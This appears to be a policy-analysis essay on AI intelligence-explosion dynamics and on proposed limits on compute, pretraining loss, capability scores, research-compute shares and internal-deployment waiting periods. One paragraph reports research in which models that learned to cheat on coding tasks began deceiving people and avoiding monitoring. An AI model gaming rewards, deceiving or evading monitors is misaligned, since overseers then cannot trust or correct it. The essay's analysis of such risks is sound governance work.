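The research equation used earlier has experiment compute, E, as its only input. With research labour, H, as a second input, it becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ × H^θ

As before, β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the efficiency multiplier A rises, and λ is the return to experiment compute. The new exponent θ is the return to labour. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. If better algorithms cut the cost of running a model as much as the cost of training it, H is proportional to A. Experiment compute is constant, so the growth rate of efficiency is

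g_A ∝ A^(θ−β)

Growth accelerates if θ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if θ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−θ) times as long as the one before.

The assumption that H rises in step with A may be wrong. Some improvements let a smaller model reach the same performance. A model half the size also needs about half as much training text, so it takes about a quarter of the compute to train but half the compute to run. If all improvements were of this kind, labour would grow only with the square root of A, and θ would have to exceed 2β. Eth and Davidson expect the compute needed for training and for running models to fall at roughly similar rates, because other methods, such as distillation, mainly reduce the compute needed to run them. They also count a gain in ability as a doubling if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number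 of copies would.

### The returns parameter

The ratio θ/β is the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The threshold for runaway growth is r = 1. Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research inputs.

Eth and Davidson work through one value on each side of the threshold. They assume that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work (θ = 1).

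| Doubling of efficiency | Time needed if r = 0.7 | Time needed if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 300 days | 73 days |

Even the fading path is very fast at first. At threefold a year, a 32-fold gain would take more than three years. Most of that speed comes from the assumed one-month start, which is a guess about how much automation would initially boost research.

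### Estimates of r

Most estimates come from fields with long records of algorithmic progress. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of several such fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, base theirs on image recognition, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published values.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
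|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.8 | |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
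| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson's overall guess for r is 1 to 4. This includes two adjustments that aren't based on measurements. Post-training methods might double r, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again.

Tadepalli argues that r above 1 is not enough, because a model in which only total labour matters implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the field's best researcher. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from limiting progress. The returns for this condition look much higher, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against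 reading this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to assess whether the loop can sustain itself. They take the return to research as 1 and estimate that the index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5). While the index rose by 16 points, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting a fourfold speed-up, or about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high. But if efficiency now grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 8%,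 unless research inputs are also growing faster. They probably are, so this calculation puts the loop near the threshold in 2026 but doesn't show on which side.

### The case against a runaway

The strongest objection is that these values of r come from years when experiment compute was growing quickly. Dividing efficiency growth by growth in the number of researchers alone credits researchers with gains that also required chips. Eth and Davidson accept that holding hardware constant could lower r significantly.

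Ho and Whitfill's inputs allow a rough correction. Ho and Whitfill put two-thirds of the weight on compute and one-third on labour, and get a combined return of about 0.95 if efficiency triples each year. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour grows, and r then depends on how well labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found evidence for both extremes.

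| How labour and experiment compute combine | r if efficiency has grown threefold a year | r if it has grown tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour easily replaces compute | rises towards 0.95 | rises towards 2.0 |
| Each keeps its weight | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Labour cannot replace compute | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |

Only one of the six cases is explosive, and it requires both a high estimate of past progress and research that can advance largely without more experiments.

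AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. Such growth takes little compute from experiments while the share is tiny, but once the share is large, each AI researcher added to a fixed stock of chips leaves less compute for experiments.

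The growth of training runs may also have inflated estimates of r, since some methods save more compute at larger scales. In a hypothetical example of Davidson's, correcting for this would lower r by about a quarter. Davidson expects the correction to be smaller in practice, but Tadepalli's central estimate is only slightly above 1, and lowering it by a quarter would give 0.81. Patel and Han's figure for the yearly efficiency gain at constant compute, 1.9-fold, gives an r of 0.75 when combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth.

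Data could also run short. If most past gains came from data, a loop that produces only better algorithms would lack the main source of those gains. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about post-training data than about better filtering of pretraining text, because AI systems could help design the tasks that later models train on.

There is also direct evidence that returns to AI research effort diminish quickly. In work reported by Cunningham and colleagues, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The result dates from July 2026 and covers one heavily studied task, so it may not apply to newer agents or less studied problems.

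Finally, a frontier training run lasts three to four months, so the efficiency of finished models cannot double every five days unless runs become much shorter. On the same chips, a run that lasts a tenth as long uses a tenth of the FLOP, which cancels out a tenfold gain in efficiency.

### Replies to the compute objection

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, they can run many more tests of that size without any new chips. This holds only if tests of that size remain informative. If useful experiments have to keep pace with the best models, each one may need as much compute as before.

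The reply also risks counting the same benefit twice. In the past, too, experiments came to need less compute, so a value of β inferred from past trends already includes that benefit. To do better than the corrected estimates, AI researchers would have to get more out of each FLOP of experiments than human researchers did.

Effective compute might run away on a fixed allowance. Eth and Davidson suggest that abundant AI labour could remove bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most promising ideas, stop each run as soon as the result is clear and analyse every result in depth. It could also concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, where tests take little compute. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, though it was scaling up a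 known method. It is harder to predict which of two new methods will be better at a larger scale if their advantages change as models grow.

Evidence from 2026 narrows the disagreement a little. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three steps and considers what METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic implies for each.

Davidson thinks the step from more capable models to more research labour is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in useful labour. A shortage of compute would weaken the next step, from labour to total research effort. If compute were a strong bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference, since by his account the growth of compute had not sped up. A twofold speed-up is therefore evidence against a strong bottleneck. It doesn't rule out one that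 appears later, when labour has outgrown compute by much more, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version. It also doesn't show that progress could continue without larger training runs, although he counts METR's statement that it saw "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as some evidence that it could. He considers the last step, from research effort to better models, slightly stronger than before, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time.

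He concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but "could go either way". That seems right, though he may have raised the likelihood too much. His update depends on METR's uncertain estimate that AI caused most of the speed-up. The finding is also consistent with compute mattering a great deal. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold rise in labour speeds up research 1.6-fold, which is within METR's range. With those numbers, r is still well below 1.

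### What a cap would still bound

A cap that covers only final training runs barely affects the loop. Companies could keep buying chips to run experiments and AI researchers, and revenue from better models would pay for more chips, so the loop would include hardware too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates several loops together. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years.

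A cap on all research and training compute cuts off the hardware loops, and the outcome then depends on r. If r is below 1, the allowance still restrains effective compute. In the case where labour and compute keep their weights, r is 0.32 and β is 1, efficiency under a freeze rises about 10-fold in five years, compared with 6.5-fold if AI labour does not grow with A. If automation also triples the pace of research at the start, efficiency rises about 40-fold. That is a large gain, but much less than the 243-fold that tripling every year would give, and each further doubling takes longer.

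Under a growth cap, chips become more numerous each year, so both experiment compute and AI labour grow. In the long run, efficiency grows at the rate

g_A = g_C × (λ + θ)/(β − θ)

where g_C is the growth rate of permitted compute, and both rates are continuous. With the same weights and the 0.2 OOMs/year limit, efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year and effective compute threefold. This bound loosens quickly as r approaches 1, because β − θ in the denominator shrinks. If past efficiency growth was tenfold a year, which makes r 0.67, the formula gives 16-fold yearly growth in efficiency and 25-fold in effective compute. The cap would still bound the growth rate, but at a level that few supporters of a cap would accept.

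If r stays above 1, the allowance sets only the starting point and the early pace. Suppose that efficiency grows tenfold a year when AI takes over the research, that θ is 1 and β is 0.5, and that experiments don't limit progress. Under the formula, efficiency then becomes infinite after about ten months. With half the chips, there are half as many AI researchers at every level of efficiency, and the same path takes 21 months. With a tenth of the chips, it takes almost nine years. A deep cut in compute could therefore delay runaway growth for a long time, whereas holding compute at today's level would delay it very little.

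### Limits to efficiency

Efficiency cannot rise without limit, because every algorithm needs some computation to reach a given performance. As methods approach the best possible ones, r has to fall to zero. A freeze on training compute therefore puts a ceiling on effective compute. If the cap instead limits how fast training compute grows, effective compute can eventually grow no faster than the permitted compute.

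Nobody knows how efficient training can become. Eth and Davidson use the human brain as a rough guide. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in the 30 years or so from birth to productive adulthood. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much. If a model needed that much compute to match a human researcher, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 500-fold gain. This estimate of the room for improvement may be too high because it omits whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, or too low because the brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible.

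Some parts of the training process may reach their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary steps whose compute requirements add up. If each step takes half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, however efficient that step becomes. Progress would spurt, then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

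Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which training compute itself sets the limit. In their formula, efficiency gains count only up to a level proportional to the size of the training run:

effective compute = min(A, C) × C

Here A and C are in units that make them comparable. Once A exceeds C, better algorithms add nothing, and effective compute stays at C². A freeze on the largest training run would then put a ceiling on effective compute, even if it didn't restrict experiments. Under the 0.2 OOMs/year limit, the ceiling would rise 2.5-fold a year (1.58²).

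They doubt that the past pattern would hold under a lasting cap. Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as academic groups already do.

A distant maximum would also give little protection against a fast loop. On the path with r = 3, efficiency rises 500-fold in about 80 days. Eth and Davidson conclude that measures based on computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers, and that governments would have to monitor those developers' research progress and test the models the developers use internally.

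## What could a limit measure instead of training compute?

A limit could apply to the results of training, such as a model's pretraining loss or its score on a capability index, or to the research that makes training more efficient. A FLOP cap stops binding when efficiency improves. Most of the alternatives do better by this criterion, but all of them are harder to check.

### What a FLOP total hides

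A FLOP total counts every operation equally, although some operations add far more capability than others. This mattered little when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, describes how reasoning training changed that.

The essay's main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably GPT-4o with additional reasoning training. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Yet scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of extra pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

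The later o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, which is an even larger gap. If 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for Epoch's index, 22 points correspond to about a 30-fold rise.

Some of the compute used to develop a model may not count toward its total. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, regulators typically count only the small model's training run. They also leave out reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

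Tools can also improve a model without more training. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model a much better programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

### A cap on effective compute

The most direct fix would be to cap effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by an efficiency multiplier (A). Lowering the FLOP limit each year in proportion to the measured gain in efficiency would be equivalent. If someone could measure A correctly, better methods would not let developers use more effective compute than the cap intended.

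Epoch AI accepts that periodic updates of this kind could work if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. But developers keep adding new stages to the training process, and nobody knows how much a FLOP adds to capability in each stage or how the stages interact, so a single multiplier for the whole process may not exist.

It is also unclear who would measure the gains. Developers have the best data, but reporting a large gain would lower their own limit, so they have a reason to underreport. Outside researchers have no such motive, but they see only finished models, and their estimates range from under twofold to sixtyfold a year. A regulator could instead require each leading developer to train models with old and new methods at a fixed budget, under an auditor's supervision. That would use some compute and expose the developer's most valuable secrets to the auditor.

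An error in the estimated rate of efficiency gain compounds each year. Suppose the regulator divides the FLOP limit by three each year to hold effective compute constant. If the true gain is sixfold a year, effective compute is 32 times too high after five years, which defeats the purpose of the cap. If the true gain is 1.5-fold a year, developers are limited after five years to 1/32 of the effective compute the regulator intended, at a large cost to them and their customers.

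Correcting the limit each year would prevent most of this. If the regulator divides its target by the value of A measured a year earlier, effective compute exceeds the target by one year's gain, and the excess doesn't compound. With a threefold annual gain, effective compute would be three times the target every year. If progress suddenly sped up to ninefold, it would be nine times the target until the next correction. The regulator would need to measure past efficiency gains, which is somewhat easier than predicting future ones.

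A falling limit also gradually loses the main attraction of counting FLOP, which is that large training runs need data centres inspectors can find, such as one with 100,000 chips. If the limit started at Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fell to a third of its value each year, it would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years and 8.5 × 10²¹ after ten. Eight H100 chips could reach the ten-year limit in about a month, and inspectors can hardly visit every office that has eight chips.

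### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on loss does not require estimating A. Pretraining loss falls as effective compute rises, so keeping loss above a fixed level also keeps the effective compute of pretraining below a fixed level. If a new method triples efficiency, the developer reaches the limit with a third of the FLOP and has to stop there.

Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements when publishing OpenAI's loss record in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The METR employee Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, was unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but called it "directionally much better than just compute", because of recent efficiency gains.

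Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, and changes to the training mix or the test format can change the measured loss. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

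The figures that oaoage takes from the reply illustrate the first drawback.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

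Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, whether or not the model earned them in the way its developers intended. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025. In that research, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring, including in situations unlike their training. If a loss limit moved most research effort into reinforcement learning, such problems might become more common while the regulated loss stayed the same.

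Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that about 52% of recent progress in the best open-weight models would have continued under a limit that stopped loss from falling. The estimate comes from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after its training data ended, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a line that predicts the capability score from loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open-weight models. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which eases the concern that OpenAI's code sample is unrepresentative.

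On these figures, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers to the leading closed models, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. A limit could slow progress more than estimated because developers of open-weight models can now learn from stronger closed ones, which raises their scores at a given loss, and under a universal limit that help would eventually run out. It could also slow progress less, since companies would put much more effort into post-training than they did in 2025.

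A loss limit is therefore not obviously stricter than a freeze on FLOP. By the earlier calculation, a freeze removes about 59% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency triples each year, and 42% if it rises ninefold. Ivanov's figures imply that a loss limit removes at most 48% of the growth in capability, though the comparison is loose. The advantage of a loss limit is that further gains in pretraining efficiency don't weaken it, as they do a freeze on FLOP.

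Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. Under this version, nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They would welcome it but prefer other proposals. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that surpasses human AI researchers. That AI could then probably build still more capable ones without breaking the limit.

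They also consider loss open to manipulation, so auditors would have to read the training code, inspect the data and test whether a model has abilities that its loss doesn't reflect. Auditors would also have to decide how to adjust the measured loss if a developer switched to a different training objective or a new tokenizer for good technical reasons.

Larsen and colleagues are less worried about some of Pachocki's own reservations. Companies currently measure loss on different data, but a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It is also unclear how far loss can still fall and which abilities appear at which level, so it is hard to choose the right moment for a limit, but they think the case for slowing down is already clear.

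### Limits on a capability index

A limit on finished models' scores on a capability index would cover gains from every stage of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that record scores began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Such a limit would have tightened automatically at that point, whether the cause was compute, better data or reinforcement learning.

A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run before it begins and predict the model's pretraining loss fairly well, but it can learn the capability score only by testing the model once it exists. A limit on a capability index is therefore better suited to restricting how a company uses a model than to preventing the company from creating it.

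The score also depends on the test conditions. Tools and longer reasoning raise it without any change to the model, so the rule has to fix which tools and how much reasoning the test allows. Later users may get better results than the test showed by giving the model more of either.

Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. According to Understanding AI, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. An index can combine many tests and add harder ones as models master the old ones, but a legal limit based on it would then depend on a steady supply of new tests and on whoever chooses them.

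The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that governments learn to measure capabilities robustly, with some private benchmarks and perhaps a focus on the ability to automate AI research. It proposes using the results mainly to adjust other limits. Since a company would have a reason to want low scores, auditors would train the model further on similar tasks to see what it can really do. Kaplan also favours using several measures together, which according to oaoage would cover overall capability, the ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

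The AI Futures Project would ideally go further and limit risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause a catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. Finding a more efficient way to build a dangerous model would raise the estimate, so this limit would restrict that too. It would also reward a company for choosing safer methods, which no limit on compute does. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to lower them.

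### Algorithmic overhang

Limits on effective compute, loss or capability stop developers from using better methods to build a larger or better model, but researchers can keep discovering those methods. The unused gains form an algorithmic overhang.

Suppose a limit holds effective compute constant for two years, while researchers keep tripling efficiency each year and chip purchases would allow the largest run to grow fivefold each year. When the limit ends, a developer can immediately apply a ninefold gain in efficiency. If it also uses all the new chips, its effective compute can rise 225-fold, to where it would have been without the limit. Under a two-year freeze on FLOP, developers would have used the efficiency gains as they found them, so the end of the freeze would allow only a 25-fold rise from the new chips.

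| Policy for two years | Rise in effective compute during the two years | Further rise available when the policy ends |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 225-fold | none stored |
| Freeze on FLOP | 9-fold | 25-fold |
| Freeze on effective compute | none | 225-fold |

A limit that works better while it lasts therefore leaves developers with more to catch up on afterwards. Catching up is fast but still takes months, because it requires a new training run. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly treats the size of an overhang separately from how fast developers can use it up.

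Unused methods are also a risk while the limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could leak or steal them, which would speed up developers who aren't bound by the agreement. A company that decided to break the agreement could also use them to catch up quickly.

They reply that delay can still be worthwhile. An overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevented. Two years in which nobody has the more capable models would allow time for safety research, better security and new laws. The limit might also last, or governments might lift it gradually. In the example, returning to the old trend over the following four years would mean 58-fold growth a year, compared with the usual 15-fold. That is uncomfortably fast, but much less abrupt than a 225-fold rise within months.

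This reply is convincing if people use the delay well. It is weaker if the most useful safety research cannot be done until the more capable models exist, because those models would then arrive in quicker succession than without the limit.

Almost every way of slowing AI leaves developers with unused capacity for further progress, but the methods differ in how much of it a developer can put to use at once. A cap on the share of compute used for research leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that the company isn't yet using.

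### A cap on the share of compute used for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips and then move most of those used for capabilities research to other work. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute going to capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. The 66% includes the small part of customer use that the company later trains on. Compute for safety research and for detecting misuse also grows. This proposal is easier to accept than one that leaves the chips idle, because the company can still earn money from them.

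The cap covers final training runs, experiments, data generation and the AI systems that help with research. It therefore restricts both C and the work that raises A, and avoids much of the overhang that a loss limit creates.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. A simple calculation suggests that a delay of this size is plausible. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, the cut makes research about 2.1 times slower. Progress that would have taken 11 months then takes 23, a delay of one year. The same cut would add more than three years to a process that would have taken three.

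That calculation ignores growth in the company's total compute. If the total triples each year, 15% of it will equal 66% of the starting total after about 16 months. A constant share is in effect a single large cut, because it leaves the growth rate of research compute unchanged, and under the research equation that rate determines how fast efficiency rises in the long run. To keep slowing research, regulators would have to lower the share repeatedly or limit the total as well.

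Efficiency gains also weaken the cap, because the same share of compute supports more research as methods improve. The cap therefore slows the feedback loop of automated research but does not stop it.

The AI Futures Project also objects that a constant share, including those in its own proposals, provides most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Time gained later would be more valuable, because the risks are higher then and more capable AI systems could help with safety research and governance. Larsen and Dean think one year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

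Under the verification scheme in the website version, by Dean and Larsen (2026), each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and the code, data or model involved. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, with short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures.

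Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, the true share under a 15% cap could be as high as 21%.

The hardest part is deciding which research counts as safety research. Much safety research also makes models more capable, and a regulator knows less about it than the company does. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results from the compute reserved for safety. A company would then gain little from using that compute for capabilities research, since it would pay for the work and its competitors would share the benefit. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at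 most 5% for capabilities research. To project the effect, the group's forecasters assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits how soon a new model may help build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement as one of five principles for future legislation. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen over time.

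Such a rule only makes AI research rely on slightly older models, without limiting efficiency or the size of training runs. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's most recent model of how quickly AI could improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays exceed the waits, presumably because time is lost again with each generation of models. They are still short because research continues during each wait with the best model that has already finished its own. Amodei has argued that another year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not provide that much time.

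The AI Futures Project proposes a longer wait of perhaps nine months. As an alternative, it suggests barring models above a certain capability score from AI research. Unlike a FLOP cap, the nine-month rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to measure efficiency. A nine-month-old model is about 8-fold behind the newest one if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about 58-fold behind if it grows 225-fold a year. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly could also accept the rule, since it would have little effect if they are right.

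A 60-day wait has the same property but would have too little effect. The gap between the newest model and the one in use would be only about 1.6-fold at the slower growth rate and 2.4-fold at the faster one.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a wait could operate. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor, and for a set period could use the model only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could continue training the same model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training partly because a block would build up an algorithmic overhang, and partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

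Auditors need a great deal of access to enforce any waiting period, because they must see what a company's AI systems are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks such auditing is feasible with some trial and error.

### Restrictions on algorithmic research

The most direct way to limit algorithmic efficiency is to restrict the research that raises it. MIRI's draft international agreement would ban some of this research so that efficiency gains don't weaken its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs over time. If a ban stopped efficiency from rising altogether, freezing training compute would also freeze effective compute.

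A ban would also prevent an algorithmic overhang, because researchers would not discover the gains. Larsen and colleagues would favour a loss limit much more if it came with measures to restrict the build-up of unused algorithms. They suggest limiting both the largest pretraining runs and progress in pretraining algorithms.

A ban on efficiency research would be hard to enforce. Half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue could have been developed on eight H100 chips, so a ban would have to cover work that needs almost no equipment. Efficiency research is also hard to separate from ordinary engineering, because a method that makes a model cheaper to serve to customers may also make the next one cheaper to train. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, their staff could keep improving how efficiently models run.

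Universities and open-weight developers publish their methods, and leading companies can read the papers. A ban that covered only the leading companies would not stop this source of progress, while a complete ban would restrict what scientists everywhere may study and publish, treating parts of computer science somewhat like weapons research. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of a company's safety work. But publication has a drawback under a cap, because it spreads efficient methods to every developer.

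These objections are strong against a complete ban but weaker against partial measures. Most of the important advances for frontier models probably still come from companies with large research budgets, and capping their compute for capabilities research would limit their experiments without restricting what anyone can think about or publish. Some efficiency gains also increase with the scale of training, and a freeze on training runs already stops those gains from growing, which further weakens the case for a ban.

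### The case for counting chips

Physical compute remains the easiest quantity to check. Epoch AI gives three reasons for keeping it: developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can examine the records afterwards, and the number means the same thing at every company. Developers can't set a capability score in advance in the same way, and loss currently isn't comparable between companies.

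A rule based on FLOP also leaves less room for argument. Inspectors who count the same chips and read the same logs should arrive at similar totals, whereas experts may reasonably disagree about whether an experiment was safety research or how to adjust a loss figure for a new tokenizer. Such disputes matter most in an agreement between rival countries, where each side will suspect the other of choosing definitions that suit it.

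The alternatives also require tracking compute. Larsen and Dean argue that any policy that slows AI development has to reduce an input, such as training compute, experiment compute or labour, or require safeguards that make companies use their inputs less efficiently. In each case, outsiders need to know that a company isn't evading the policy on chips it hasn't reported. For example, a limit on loss would do little if outsiders didn't know which training runs took place.

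Compute also still indicates where the most capable models will appear, since they tend to come from the developers that spend the most on it. Epoch AI suggests using compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and other evidence to judge what those models can do. A threshold used this way can tolerate a large error in A that a cap meant to hold back capability can't, because a model that crosses the threshold unnecessarily only has to undergo tests.
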